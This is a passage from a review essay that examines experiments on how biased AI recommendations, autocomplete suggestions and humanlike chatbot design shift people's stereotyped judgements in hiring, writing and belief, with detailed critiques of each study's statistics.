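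Glickman and Sharot came closer to this design, because the generated portraits were gone when people chose again. They found an effect of 0.46 standard deviations. The task and material differed, so this number is not directly comparable with 2.59, but it gives an idea of how much smaller an influence may look once the output is gone.

The effect of visible advice matters even if it leaves people's associations unchanged. Recruiters, teachers and loan officers usually see the recommendation when they decide, and the person they turn down suffers the same loss either way.

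### Hiring with a biased assistant

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this kind of influence on hiring, using racial instead of gender stereotypes. Online participants in the United States read a job description and five short résumés, then had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified men, two White and two either Black, Asian or Hispanic. Names and club roles, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, indicated each man's race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check.

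Each participant did this four times, first without an AI recommendation and then, in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations from a simulated AI. The neutral AI recommended one White and one non-White candidate. The moderately biased AI favoured White candidates about as often as three real language models had when the researchers used them to rank résumés, or favoured non-White candidates equally often. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one racial group and neither from the other.

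Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so the researchers recorded which group received the majority of choices. The final analysis covered 1,526 choices by 528 people. The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose more White candidates than non-White ones. High-status jobs included nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and low-status jobs included housekeeper and usher.

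| Simulated AI recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favours non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Recommends only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Without biased advice, people did not significantly favour either group. With moderate bias, their choices never differed significantly from the AI's preferences. They reliably departed from the AI's advice only when the bias was total, and even then they followed it in roughly nine cases out of ten.

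For high-status jobs, advice favoring White candidates shifted people's choices by about 41 percentage points from those they made alone, and advice favoring non-White candidates shifted them by about 40. Participants with no initial preference followed advice against the stereotype as readily as advice in line with it. This is consistent with the idea that much of the asymmetry in the trait experiments came from people's initial bias.

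The candidates' equal qualifications make the result easier to interpret, but they also make the effect larger. A recruiter choosing among four equally good people loses nothing by accepting the AI's suggestion, and participants had little else to separate the candidates in four minutes. The severely biased AI named two candidates from the same group, so accepting both names determined which group had the majority. Participants would have better reason to object if the AI passed over someone clearly stronger, but this experiment did not test how often they would. Real shortlists often contain candidates who are hard to tell apart, and a small effect repeated over thousands of decisions would add up to a large difference between groups.

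A lesser weakness is that the choice without AI always came first, so practice could affect any comparison with it, but comparisons with the neutral recommendation, which came in random order, support the same conclusions. Wilson and colleagues also discarded the 345 choices, out of 2,300, in which the participant picked the unqualified man. The AI never recommended him, so careless people who followed its advice stayed in the analysis more often than careless people who didn't, which may slightly exaggerate agreement with the AI.

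### Associations that did not predict the choices

Participants also took an IAT that paired racial groups with high and low status. On average, they linked White people with high status more readily than Black people (0.26), Asian people (0.40) or Hispanic people (0.47), yet they treated the candidates about equally when they chose without AI. When the AI was biased, they produced discriminatory results whatever their associations were. Adding people's IAT scores or their stated beliefs about the groups' competence did not improve the prediction of their choices. That analysis was exploratory, and one IAT and a few choices per person are too little to detect a weak link.

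People's opinion of the advice mattered more. Those who called it poor were less influenced, but for high-status jobs they were still about 45% less likely to favour White candidates when the AI recommended only non-White ones than when they chose alone.

Among people who said that the recommendations had not been important to their decisions, choices shifted by only 4% on average when the severe bias matched the stereotype, with White candidates recommended for high-status jobs and non-White candidates for low-status ones. When the bias reversed the stereotype, their choices shifted by 49%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise and discount familiar kinds of bias but miss unfamiliar ones. In an earlier experiment they describe, with 260 people choosing between German and Turkish candidates, participants also relied less on the advice once they noticed that it was biased. But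 people rated the importance of the recommendations after making their choices. Someone who had gone against the recommendations would naturally say that they hadn't mattered, so the ratings may partly reflect people's choices instead of explaining them.

### Taking an IAT before choosing

Half the participants took the IAT before the hiring task and half after. Among those who did the hiring task first, White candidates did better for high-status jobs than for low-status ones. Among those who took the IAT first, this difference shrank or reversed. The combined effect of task order and job status was significant (p = 0.006).

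The change was clearest in high-status jobs, where taking the test first raised the preference for Black candidates by 13.0% and for Hispanic candidates by 12.7%. It also lowered Asian candidates' share of low-status jobs by 12.6%. However, none of the individual before-and-after comparisons was significant. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) omits this caveat. It reports that bias "dropped 13%" when participants began with the test and adds that companies might use such tests in training.

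The evidence for that advice is weak. The significant effect was on the gap between high- and low-status jobs across all conditions combined, including those with no AI and with a neutral AI. Wilson and colleagues did not find that taking the IAT changed how strongly people followed the AI. They also told participants that the study was about whether AI recommendations were efficient and resembled human choices. Five minutes of sorting faces or names by race and status would make many people suspect otherwise, and they may therefore have chosen more carefully. Giving the comparison group an IAT about flowers and insects would have matched the length of the task without revealing the subject.

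Because IAT scores did not predict choices, Wilson and colleagues think the test may work by reminding people of the stereotype, and that other reminders might work just as well. Owen and Rury gave the same explanation for their results, although in their study the reminder moved men's course choices towards the stereotype.

The order of tasks also allows a test that Wilson and colleagues do not include in their main analysis. Participants who took the IAT last had just seen recommendations that, by random assignment, either matched or contradicted racial stereotypes. If biased advice changes implicit associations, the two groups' scores should differ. Each group probably has about 130 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. Wilson and colleagues have made the anonymised data public.

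## Experiments with writing suggestions

Hiring tools that recommend a candidate leave the recruiter to agree or disagree, whereas autocomplete supplies words for the recruiter's own sentence. If she accepts "warm and friendly" as a description of an applicant, she has made the claim herself, and her colleagues will read it as her opinion. She could dismiss a stereotypical phrase she had only read, but by writing it she has taken a position, and people's views tend to move towards what they have said.

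### How describing someone changes the describer

Psychologists call this tendency the saying-is-believing effect. In the usual experiment, people read about a stranger whose behaviour is open to interpretation, then describe him to someone who likes or dislikes him. They adjust the description to suit the listener, and later they remember the stranger as they described him.

In *The Audience-Tuning Effect of Negative Stereotypes in Communication*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested whether this also happens with a stereotype. In their first experiment, 39 students read about Li Ming, a member of China's "rich second generation", children of wealthy parents whom many Chinese people regard as arrogant and wasteful. His behaviour was ambiguous; for example, he went surfing and kayaking without training, which could seem adventurous or rash. Each student described him in writing for a reader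 who supposedly liked or disliked him, played an unrelated game for ten minutes, and then wrote down what they remembered.

Two raters scored the texts from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). On the passages related to the stereotype, the descriptions averaged 1.38 for a friendly reader and −1.61 for a hostile one. The recollections averaged 0.33 and −1.97, so most of the gap remained. According to the paper, the students recalled "their original descriptions". If they took this to mean their own messages, an accurate memory of what they had written would produce the same pattern, which weakens this result.

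In a second experiment by Ye and colleagues, the students' memory followed the description only when they wanted to communicate with their reader. *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel* similarly reports that writers' impressions shifted only when they considered their audience trustworthy enough. The usual explanation is that people rely on others to decide what someone is like when the evidence is ambiguous, and treat a view as fact once they seem to share it with someone they trust. Writers who use autocomplete are not trying to match its opinion, so the effect may be weaker for them, unless they treat the suggestion as a second opinion.

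An older explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having said something one doesn't believe, which people reduce by changing the belief. If this is right, people's beliefs should change more when they freely choose to make the statement. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. People who wrote an essay against their own view changed their attitudes more than people who wrote a neutral essay, but a greater sense of choice made no significant difference. The result casts doubt on dissonance as the explanation, but supports the simpler claim that writing something can shift the writer's attitude towards it.

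### Describing Jennifer and John

Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, tested autocomplete in a hiring task. They recruited 672 people in the United States to compare two recent graduates applying for a financial analyst job. The applicants, Jennifer and John, had matching degrees, grades and test scores, but John played soccer and Jennifer did yoga and pilates.

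The résumés then disappeared, and participants wrote about 150 words on each candidate from memory. Pressing the Tab key brought up three short phrases from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. John's suggestions were always neutral. For Jennifer, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three kinds of phrase:

- neutral, such as "learns from feedback"
- warmth, which matches the stereotype of women, such as "makes others feel included"
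- competence, which contradicts it, such as "confident in financial analysis"

The assistant also matched the tone of the participant's sentence. A participant who began to criticise Jennifer might see "indecisive under pressure" in the warmth group and "takes charge too much" in the competence group. On average, participants accepted 73% of the suggestions they saw for Jennifer, and 39% of the words in their evaluations of her came from the assistant.

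Participants then compared the candidates on several traits, on a seven-point scale where higher numbers favoured Jennifer. They also chose whom to hire, proposed salaries, and said whom they would trust to lead a difficult project and whom they would enjoy working with. The table compares the warmth and competence groups with the neutral group.

| Outcome for Jennifer | Warmth phrases against neutral | Competence phrases against neutral |
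|---|---|---|
| Competence words, as a share of the text | −0.6 points | +3.0 points |
| Warmth words, as a share of the text | +3.0 points | −1.8 points |
| Rating for technical skill | −0.28 | +0.22 (not significant) |
| Rating for warmth | +0.35 | −0.39 |
| Rating for friendliness | +0.42 | −0.30 |
| Chosen as the more enjoyable colleague | About 71%, against 67% (not significant) | About 57%, against 67% |
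| Chosen for the job | 40%, against 42% (not significant) | 45%, against 42% (not significant) |

Both kinds of suggestion changed the wording. In an evaluation of average length, 3 percentage points is about five words. The warmth phrases also made Jennifer seem warmer and less technically skilled than the neutral phrases did, but there is no evidence that they harmed her chances. Participants in the neutral group already preferred John for the job and offered him more money.

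The clearest effects of the competence phrases on the ratings were that Jennifer seemed less warm and less friendly. Liu and colleagues say in their abstract that participants who saw these phrases judged Jennifer more competent and selected her as the leader. Both claims depend mainly on the comparison with the warmth group. Ninety-eight people in the competence group trusted Jennifer to lead, compared with 75 in the warmth group (p = 0.03), but the competence group did not differ reliably from the neutral group. A company might see such a gain if it replaced stereotypical suggestions with counter-stereotypical ones, but might not if it replaced neutral ones.

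The hiring result is too imprecise to show that the suggestions made no difference. Compared with neutral phrases, the competence phrases could have lowered Jennifer's chance of getting the job by 6 percentage points or raised it by 12. The researchers planned for about 200 people per group and expected to detect small effects, but by the standard formula, groups of that size could reliably detect only differences of at least about 14 points.

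### The salary gap and the missing dose-response relation

Liu and colleagues also conclude that the competence phrases eliminated a pay gap. In the neutral group, participants offered Jennifer $64,132 and John $65,116, a significant gap of $984. The gap was also significant in the warmth group ($671), but not in the competence group ($356).

The claim depends on how much the gap differs between groups. The gaps in the neutral and competence groups differ by $628, with a standard error of about $450 (p ≈ 0.16) by a rough calculation from the published test statistics, so chance could easily have produced the difference. The gap was also smaller with stereotypical phrases than with neutral ones, the opposite of what one would expect if stereotypical wording lowered Jennifer's pay.

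The researchers tested five measures of how much participants used the suggestions, including how many they saw, what share they accepted and how much of the final text came from the assistant. None was consistently related to Jennifer's salary or her chance of getting the job, although people who used more of the phrases should have changed more if writing them changes the writer's judgement. Liu and colleagues suggest that just seeing the phrases may be enough to change judgement, in which case accepting a phrase would have no more effect than reading it.

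The phrases may also have had too little effect on those decisions for the amount to matter. The analysis can't distinguish these possibilities, because participants chose how many suggestions to request. Someone who requests many may be unusually careful, or may remember little about Jennifer. In the warmth group, people who saw more suggestions offered her slightly more money. Liu and colleagues did not report the same analysis for the trait ratings, which the suggestions had clearly changed and which were most likely to show a relation. A cleaner test would randomly assign participants to see, say, four, eight or sixteen sets of suggestions.

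### Whether people penalised Jennifer for seeming competent

Jennifer's loss of appeal as a colleague resembles what psychologists call backlash, in which people dislike women who behave in ways they consider masculine. Earlier research supports the idea, and backlash would seriously hinder this kind of correction. However, most participants in the competence group still said they would enjoy working with Jennifer more than with John, so the phrases reduced her advantage without reversing it.

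The wording of the suggestions offers a simpler explanation. The negative phrases in the competence group included "less attuned to others' needs" and "can appear less collaborative". Participants who accepted these phrases had written that Jennifer was hard to work with, and their evaluations were still on the screen when they rated her. They might have marked John down just as much after writing the same things about him. To test for backlash, researchers would need to offer another group the same phrases about John and see whether participants marked him down less. They could also offer phrases that praised Jennifer's competence without criticising her manner, to see whether her lower ratings were avoidable.

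### Stories written on a phone keyboard

In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) studied single-word suggestions like those on phone keyboards. Their analysis covered 414 people, who each wrote seven very short stories on their phones. The researchers supplied the opening words of each story, such as "I went to the doctor yesterday. The doctor said that". For 340 of the participants, up to three suggested next words appeared automatically as they wrote. The other 74 received no suggestions.

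For each story, the researchers instructed a language model to suggest either stereotypic characters, such as a male doctor, or counter-stereotypic ones, such as a female doctor. A participant could get both kinds in different stories, which made the study's purpose harder to guess. The table shows the number of stereotypic characters participants wrote per counter-stereotypic one. In the wedding stories, the stereotypic choice was a partner of the other gender.

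| Character | No suggestions | Stereotypic suggestions | Counter-stereotypic suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective's partner | 6.4 | 10.3 | 1.4 |
| President | 14.7 | 34.3 | 2.4 |
| Doctor | 6.3 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| Person marrying Joe | 12.0 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| Person marrying Sherry | 5.7 | 8.3 | 1.4 |

Whether the two kinds of suggestion influenced writers equally depends on how influence is measured. Compared with no suggestions, stereotypic suggestions did not significantly change the stories for any character, while counter-stereotypic ones did for every character except Joe's partner. Yet writers were more likely to reject suggestions that would make the detective or the president a woman than suggestions that would make them a man, by nearly half a standard deviation in both cases.

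These results are consistent because unassisted writers already made most of the characters men. A suggestion of "he" therefore often matched what the writer was about to type anyway. Similarly, people in the face-rating experiments by Allan and colleagues would have picked some of the recommended traits without advice.

The study provides stronger evidence that counter-stereotypic suggestions have an effect than that stereotypic ones have none. With only 74 people in the comparison group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more in each story. For four of the five characters, the ratio was more stereotypic when the suggestions were stereotypic, so a modest effect is quite possible.

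Counter-stereotypic characters also never outnumbered stereotypic ones, even when every suggestion was counter-stereotypic. Baumler and Daumé estimate that if a keyboard suggested male and female detectives equally often, about 25.5% of the detectives in the resulting stories would be women. To match the actual US figure of 26.3%, it would have to suggest women 52.2% of the time. These estimates assume that the share of women in the stories rises linearly with their share in the suggestions. They also come from fiction, and someone texting a friend about a real doctor is unlikely to change the doctor's gender because of a suggestion.

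Writers sometimes accepted only part of a suggestion. When the model suggested a threatening female president, participants wrote about female presidents more often than people without suggestions did, but portrayed them as benevolent. People who described their English as elementary replaced suggested words least often, so biased suggestions may have more influence on people writing in a language they are still learning.

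### Career plans written with a biased chatbot

*Contaminated Collaboration* (June 2026) describes the clearest case of stereotypical assistance making people's writing more stereotypical. In a supervised laboratory, 123 university students each wrote a career plan of at least 200 words for a recent graduate, based on a short biography that was identical for male and female graduates except for the name and pronouns. One group had no AI, another used a chatbot told to ignore gender stereotypes, and a third used a chatbot told to recommend stereotypical jobs and deny being biased.

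A program classified each sentence as agentic (about independence or achievement) or communal (about warmth or cooperation), and an essay's agency score was the share of its sentences that were agentic. The researchers also checked whether the recommended job matched the graduate's gender. They counted a job as male if more than 60% of its American workers were men, and as female if more than 60% were women.

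| Group | Agency score, male graduate | Agency score, female graduate | Jobs that matched the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.75 | 0.63 | 45% |
| Chatbot told to avoid stereotypes | 0.68 | 0.64 | 39% |
| Biased chatbot | 0.72 | 0.48 | 71% |

The biased chatbot affected wording only in essays about women, which had significantly lower agency scores than in either of the other groups. Essays about men hardly differed between groups. With the biased chatbot, 70% of female graduates received a recommendation for a mostly female job, compared with 15% when the chatbot had instructions to avoid stereotypes.

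The paper also describes the gap between essays about men and women as significantly larger with the biased chatbot than without AI (0.24 versus 0.12), but the published statistics imply a p-value of about 0.09 for the difference. The job recommendations differed more clearly (p = 0.024), although this result would not remain significant after a strict correction for the three comparisons.

Users of the chatbot with instructions to avoid stereotypes recommended jobs usually held by men about 60% of the time, for both men and women. The chatbot's low rate of matches arose partly because users recommended these jobs to women. This may widen women's options, but it also means that few graduates of either gender were steered towards teaching or social work.

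None of the 42 students who used the biased chatbot reported anything unusual about its suggestions. They rated its influence on their choice of career at 3.50 out of 5, close to the 3.71 from students who used the other chatbot. The researchers infer that students can absorb stereotypes without knowing it. But each student wrote about only one graduate, so they never saw how the chatbot treated a person of the other gender. If it sensibly suggests social work for a woman who volunteers, a student has no reason to suspect that it would have given different advice for a man with the same biography.

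### How the suggestions reached the writer

The interfaces differed in when suggestions appeared, how long they were and how easily writers could ignore them.

| Study | When suggestions appeared | Length | Freedom to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | When the writer pressed Tab | Short phrase | Had to view suggestions at least eight times, but could reject them all |
| Baumler and Daumé | Automatically, while typing | Single word | Could always type something else |
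| *Contaminated Collaboration* | In reply to the writer's messages | Up to a whole essay | Had to send at least three messages, then wrote the final text |

People who request a suggestion may be readier to accept it because they are looking for words. Automatic suggestions also reach people who already know what they want to say and can ignore them. Longer suggestions can supply more of the content. The word "she" sets a character's gender, "takes charge too much" adds a judgement, and a chatbot can provide the argument as well. Baumler and Daumé cite earlier work in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced writers' opinions more than shorter ones did, and think that using single words may have limited the effects in their own study.

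These experiments cannot show which feature matters most, because they also differed in task, participants and strength of bias. The chatbot's instructions, for example, were far more blatantly biased than any a company would knowingly release. *Reactive Writers* (2026) focuses on suggestions at the cursor, the most common form in email and word processors. It draws on interviews with 19 people about replays of their own writing sessions and on logs from 1,291 sessions. Similar replays could help explain the Jennifer results by showing whether participants accepted a phrase because they agreed with it or because it finished the sentence.

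Participants in these experiments were never quite as free to ignore suggestions as they would be in daily life. Liu and colleagues required people to look at the suggestions, and online participants who want to finish quickly may accept phrases they would reject at work. Baumler and Daumé told their participants that accepting suggestions quickly and exclusively might affect their pay, but 28.5% of those with suggestions still received a warning for taking more than 90% of a story's words from the keyboard's suggestions.

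### What the experiments measured in the writers

None of these experiments gave writers an IAT or another established implicit measure, so none shows whether writing a stereotype strengthens the association behind it. Liu and colleagues came closest to measuring a change in the writer, because they recorded participants' judgements as well as their text. But those judgements concerned one applicant, so they measured stereotype application, not what participants thought of women in general.

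Baumler and Daumé ended their study with a survey on how warm, competent and conservative various groups are seen to be. They asked participants to answer as their ten closest friends would, to encourage candor, and used the results to explain who accepted which suggestions. People who reported that women were seen as more competent than men wrote more female detectives when the keyboard suggested them. Most writers had seen both stereotypic and counter-stereotypic suggestions by then, so the researchers couldn't tell from the survey how either kind had affected their beliefs. They also timed decisions about suggestions and found that writers sometimes took longer over counter-stereotypic ones, but not in the doctor or president stories. These delays may reflect surprise or reading time as well as a stereotypic association.

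In *Contaminated Collaboration*, the only evidence about the writers themselves is their rating of the chatbot's influence. The essays and job choices could have become more stereotypical simply because students copied from the chatbot, as some may have done. Students could edit the final text, but that doesn't show they believed it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found that opinionated autocomplete shifted writers' own attitudes, but toward public policy rather than social groups.

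To find out whether writing has a similar effect on stereotypes, researchers could add an unassisted final stage and an IAT to the hiring experiment, which lacked both, as did the face-rating experiments. In the final stage, participants would put their notes away and assess a new woman and a new man. Another group would only read finished evaluations containing the same phrases. If the writers then judged the new woman differently from the readers, the difference would come from having put the stereotype into their own words.

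## Experiments that change the presentation and keep the content

In the writing experiments, the groups saw different words. To test interface design on its own, researchers have to keep the words the same and change only how they appear or what readers learn about them. Such changes should matter most if the accepted-claim account of exposure is right, because they may alter how much readers believe the output.

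Few experiments change only the presentation and keep the content the same. In the image search study, the picture group saw more gender information than the text group. The evidence that fluent descriptions persuade people more than highlighted traits came from comparing separate experiments.

### A chatbot that seems to type

Many chatbots reveal an answer a few words at a time, as if someone were typing it. Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues (2024), in *Stereo-typing*, tested whether this animation makes a stereotype more convincing. They had 990 people interact with a chatbot that endorsed the false claim that men outperform women in mathematics, and showed the animation to only some of them. The animation increased women's belief in the claim and their willingness to share it. A conference poster on the same experiment, *Stereo-Typing* (Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2025),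 gives a p-value below .001 for women's belief.

The next version, *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Reinforce the Credibility of a Sexist Stereotype*, narrowed the reported effect to politically conservative women. Neither liberal women nor conservative men rated the chatbot's claim as more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features, meaning interface elements that make it seem human. The latest version, *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women’s Belief in Sexist Stereotypes*, adds a result for liberal women. In the last of its four experiments, the chatbot stated a different gender stereotype, one that liberals are more inclined to believe, and the chatbot's lifelike features influenced liberal women indirectly.

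| Version | Experiments | Participants | Who believed the stereotype more when the chatbot was lifelike |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2024) | 1 | 990 | Women |
| Second (2025) | 2 | 2,065 | Conservative women |
| Latest | 4 | 2,774 | Conservative women; liberal women indirectly, for another stereotype |

The second and third rows are hard to reconcile with the first. Suppose that half of the 990 people were women, with about 250 using each version of the chatbot. A p-value of .001 then implies a difference of about 0.30 standard deviations between the versions. If only conservative women had responded to the animation, and they made up two-fifths of the women, the difference among them would have to be about 0.74 standard deviations, which is very large for an animation. It is more likely that the first estimate was too high, or that liberal women also responded a little.

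As with the age groups in Kiritchenko and colleagues' study, only a direct comparison could show that conservative and liberal women respond differently, and this comparison would need far more participants than detecting an effect in either group.

The totals in the table appear to be cumulative, in which case the two newest experiments had 709 participants between them. Even if one had half of those people, all liberal women in two equal groups, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.30 standard deviations or larger. An earlier draft with the same title called all four experiments preregistered, but the latest draft omits the word. The omission may reflect a minor departure from the plan in one experiment, but it is a reason to put more weight on the first two experiments.

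Williams-Ceci and colleagues speculate that conservative women might be the ones affected because two conditions may both be necessary. The reader's politics must make her more likely to believe the stereotype, and the stereotype must be about her own group, which can cause social identity threat, the discomfort of seeing one's group devalued. For the claim about mathematics, conservative men meet only the first condition and liberal women only the second.

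The explanation fits the first results well, but it could have fitted other results almost as easily. Threat might just as well make a woman reject the claim, much as Kiritchenko and colleagues think their readers pushed back against crude insults. The experiment with liberal women was a better test, because the theory made a prediction about them. An indirect effect is weaker support for the theory than the strong support a clear rise in their ratings would have given, because of how researchers calculate indirect effects.

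### From an animation to a belief

In the proposed path, lifelike features make the chatbot seem to have a mind, which makes it seem more trustworthy, and that trust makes its claims seem more accurate.

The first step is plausible because chatbot interfaces borrow the signals that people use with each other. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) gives the example of the dots that a messaging app shows while a friend is writing. Earlier research found that people who see a typing indicator take a delay as a sign of what the other person is thinking. Many AI tools show a flashing cursor, although nobody is typing. The gradual display partly reflects how a language model works, since it produces its answer piece by piece, but a designer could hold the text back until it is complete.

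Other experiments confirm that design affects how human a chatbot seems, though the effects are small. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight chatbots that differed in whether they had a human photograph, whether they had a human name, and whether their wording was human-like or machine-like. The design explained only 1.6% of the variation in how human-like people found the chatbot, and the wording mattered more than the photograph or the name. If this carries over to typing animations, they may be one of the weaker ways to make a chatbot seem human, and a warm, chatty style one of the stronger ones.

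Seeming human is also different from seeming to have a mind. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), people rated the most human-like chatbot 0.39 points higher on the item "humanlike" than the least human-like one, but their ratings of its intelligence, competence and consciousness did not differ significantly. The effect on "humanlike" was not significant in Egypt, India or Japan, although the researchers warn against firm conclusions about single countries. Williams-Ceci and colleagues report that perceived mind was the part of human-likeness that mattered. Their result therefore depends on human-like design increasing perceived mind, an effect that did not appear for every mental quality in this larger experiment.

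People's ideas about a chatbot's mind also change when the chatbot stays the same. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were under five minutes long and shared most of their script, but presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Those who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and a second study of 604 people nine months later found the same.

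The videos about machines and tools did not change these ratings of perceived mind, but they did affect other opinions, including trust in what language models produce. In the second study, participants who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. A reminder of how the system works may make people read more carefully, though Chen and colleagues tested this with factual questions, not stereotypes.

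### What a mediation analysis can show

Williams-Ceci and colleagues support the path with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through intermediate steps. For a path of this kind, the researcher estimates three numbers:

- a, how much lifelike features raise perceived mind
- b, how much trust rises with each extra point of perceived mind
- c, how much rated accuracy rises with each extra point of trust

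The indirect effect is their product:

indirect effect = a × b × c

Suppose the features raise perceived mind by 0.40 points, each point of perceived mind goes with 0.50 points more trust, and each point of trust goes with 0.60 points more rated accuracy. The indirect effect is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.60, or 0.12 points. The total effect is the gap in rated accuracy between the two groups, which equals the indirect effect plus any effect the features have by other routes. If the animation also irritates people and so lowers their ratings by 0.12 points, the total effect is zero, although the indirect effect is still 0.12.

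Liberal women can therefore be "indirectly influenced" without, on average, rating the stereotype as more accurate. For someone deciding whether to remove an animation, the relevant number is the total effect.

The other difficulty is that only exposure to the lifelike features is randomized. Randomization prevents other causes from confounding a and the total effect, but b and c are correlations between people's answers. Someone who already believes that men are better at mathematics may trust the chatbot because its answers match her belief, in which case belief produces trust, not the reverse. Some people also choose high numbers on every scale, which makes all the answers correlate.

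Either problem can create an indirect effect where no path exists. If lifelike features make a chatbot seem more human, as they usually do, and trust and accuracy correlate for any reason, the product of the three numbers will be positive. A positive product shows only that the data are compatible with the proposed path, though a product near zero would have counted against it.

A stronger test would alter perceived mind directly. Researchers could show half the participants the companion video and half the machine video, then have everyone read the same stereotype from a chatbot without animation. If the companion group rated the stereotype as more accurate, perceived mind, or something close to it, would have caused the difference.

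Text that appears as if typed also changes how people read. The words arrive at a fixed pace, so readers may spend longer on each one, or lose patience and skim. Williams-Ceci and colleagues say they ruled out one alternative cognitive explanation. A useful further control would be text that appears at the same speed without looking typed, such as paragraphs that fade in.

### Rated accuracy and belief

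The main outcome in the later versions was how accurate people thought the chatbot's claim was. These ratings show whether people treat an output as information, but not whether their general beliefs about women have changed.

Both groups also read the stereotype, so the difference between them shows what the lifelike features add, but not whether reading the stereotype raised anyone's belief in it. A plain chatbot's assertion might make women doubt the claim, with lifelike features reducing that doubt. To find out, researchers need a baseline group that rates the same claim without seeing a chatbot endorse it. The latest version nevertheless concludes that brief interactions with AI can shift stereotype beliefs, and recommends that developers make their applications less human-like.

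That recommendation is easy to follow and may be sensible for other reasons. On stereotypes, though, the experiments support only the narrower conclusion that some women find a stereotypic claim more credible when the chatbot making it seems alive.

Accuracy ratings also don't show whether lifelike features make the stereotype come to mind more readily. In the undergraduate thesis *Designed to Please*, Feuer (2026) measured implicit and explicit gender stereotypes after 202 participants planned a trip with a voice agent. The agent had a male or a female voice, was either very sycophantic or not, and never stated a stereotype. Feuer was testing the worry that female-sounding assistants that agree with everything teach people to associate women with subservience.

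Neither the voice nor the sycophancy changed stereotypes on either kind of measure. But the worry is about the combination, so the relevant test is whether sycophancy has a different effect in a female voice than in a male one. With about 50 people in each of the four groups, an experiment can reliably detect such a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations. Feuer reasonably concludes that one short interaction is unlikely to reinforce gender stereotypes and that the wider worry remains open. Participants had more emotional trust in an agent whose voice matched their own gender. If trust makes a claim believable, a woman might find a stereotype about women more persuasive in a female voice.

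### Telling readers that some statements came from AI

Source disclosure changes what readers know about the output but not how it looks. Serrano and colleagues tested it on the autocomplete suggestions they had collected. They built two questionnaires, A and B, each with 20 stereotypic statements from autocomplete, such as "men suppress their feelings", and 20 accurate statements written by people, such as that women tend to hold fewer positions of power. Participants rated every statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

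Before questionnaire B, participants read that some of the statements came from AI, but not which ones. Questionnaire A had no such notice. Questionnaire C contained 40 outdated beliefs, such as the belief that cold weather causes colds, with a warning that they might be outdated. Four groups each answered two questionnaires, five days apart.

| Group | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, no notice | B, AI notice |
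| 2 | B, AI notice | A, no notice |
| 3 | A, no notice | C, outdated beliefs |
| 4 | C, outdated beliefs | B, AI notice |

Of the 122 participants, 116 returned for the second round. Only the first two groups answered both A and B, so the researchers could compare ratings with and without the notice for 58 people. The table gives the median for each kind of statement.

| Statements | Time without notice | Time with notice | Rating without notice | Rating with notice |
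|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypic, from autocomplete | 2,929 ms | 2,970 ms | 3 | 3 |
| Accurate, written by people | 2,909 ms | 3,218 ms | 4 | 5 |

The AI disclosure notice made no significant difference to how much people agreed with the stereotypic statements or how quickly they responded to them. With the notice, people took 309 milliseconds longer to respond to the accurate statements (p = 0.011), and their agreement rose, but not significantly. The clearest result was that people agreed much more with the accurate statements than with the stereotypic ones, with or without the notice.

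Serrano and colleagues conclude that AI-generated content does not automatically raise doubts about its credibility, and that people may examine it less closely than human writing. The experiment can't support the second claim, because participants never knew which statements were which. Someone sceptical about AI could not have known to doubt "men suppress their feelings" rather than the statement about positions of power. A label on a particular sentence, as in a chatbot or search engine, might have a different effect.

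The 309-millisecond difference may also have nothing to do with the notice. The notice always appeared with questionnaire B and never with questionnaire A, so any difference between the two sets of statements looks like an effect of disclosure. Across all 40 statements, both groups were slower on B, by 273 milliseconds in Group 1 and 144 in Group 2, although neither difference was significant. Longer or odder statements in B would produce the same pattern. Serrano and colleagues acknowledge that the length and wording of the statements may explain part of what they found. Giving half of the participants the notice with A and the other half with B would have separated the effect of the notice from that of the statements.

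The slowdown was significant in Group 1, which saw the notice second, but not in Group 2, which saw it first. The researchers infer that knowing about AI in the first round carried over into the second. Chance is the simpler explanation, since there were only 28 people in one group and 30 in the other, and the effect sizes were not far apart (0.41 and 0.27).

The null result for stereotypes is weak evidence for several reasons. By the usual calculation, testing 58 people twice can reliably detect only changes of about 0.37 standard deviations or more (2.80 / √58), so the study could have missed a smaller one. Medians on a five-point scale can also hide a change, since a fair number of people could move from 3 to 2 without changing the median. And the notice was a very mild form of disclosure, because it referred only to "some" of the statements.

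The sample is a particular problem in light of the lifelike chatbot studies. It had 89 men, 32 women and one person who chose "Other". If the women were spread evenly, only about 15 answered both A and B. The study could not have detected an effect like the one Williams-Ceci and colleagues report, which was limited to women with certain political views. For the same reason, its finding that men and women responded alike is weak evidence that they do.

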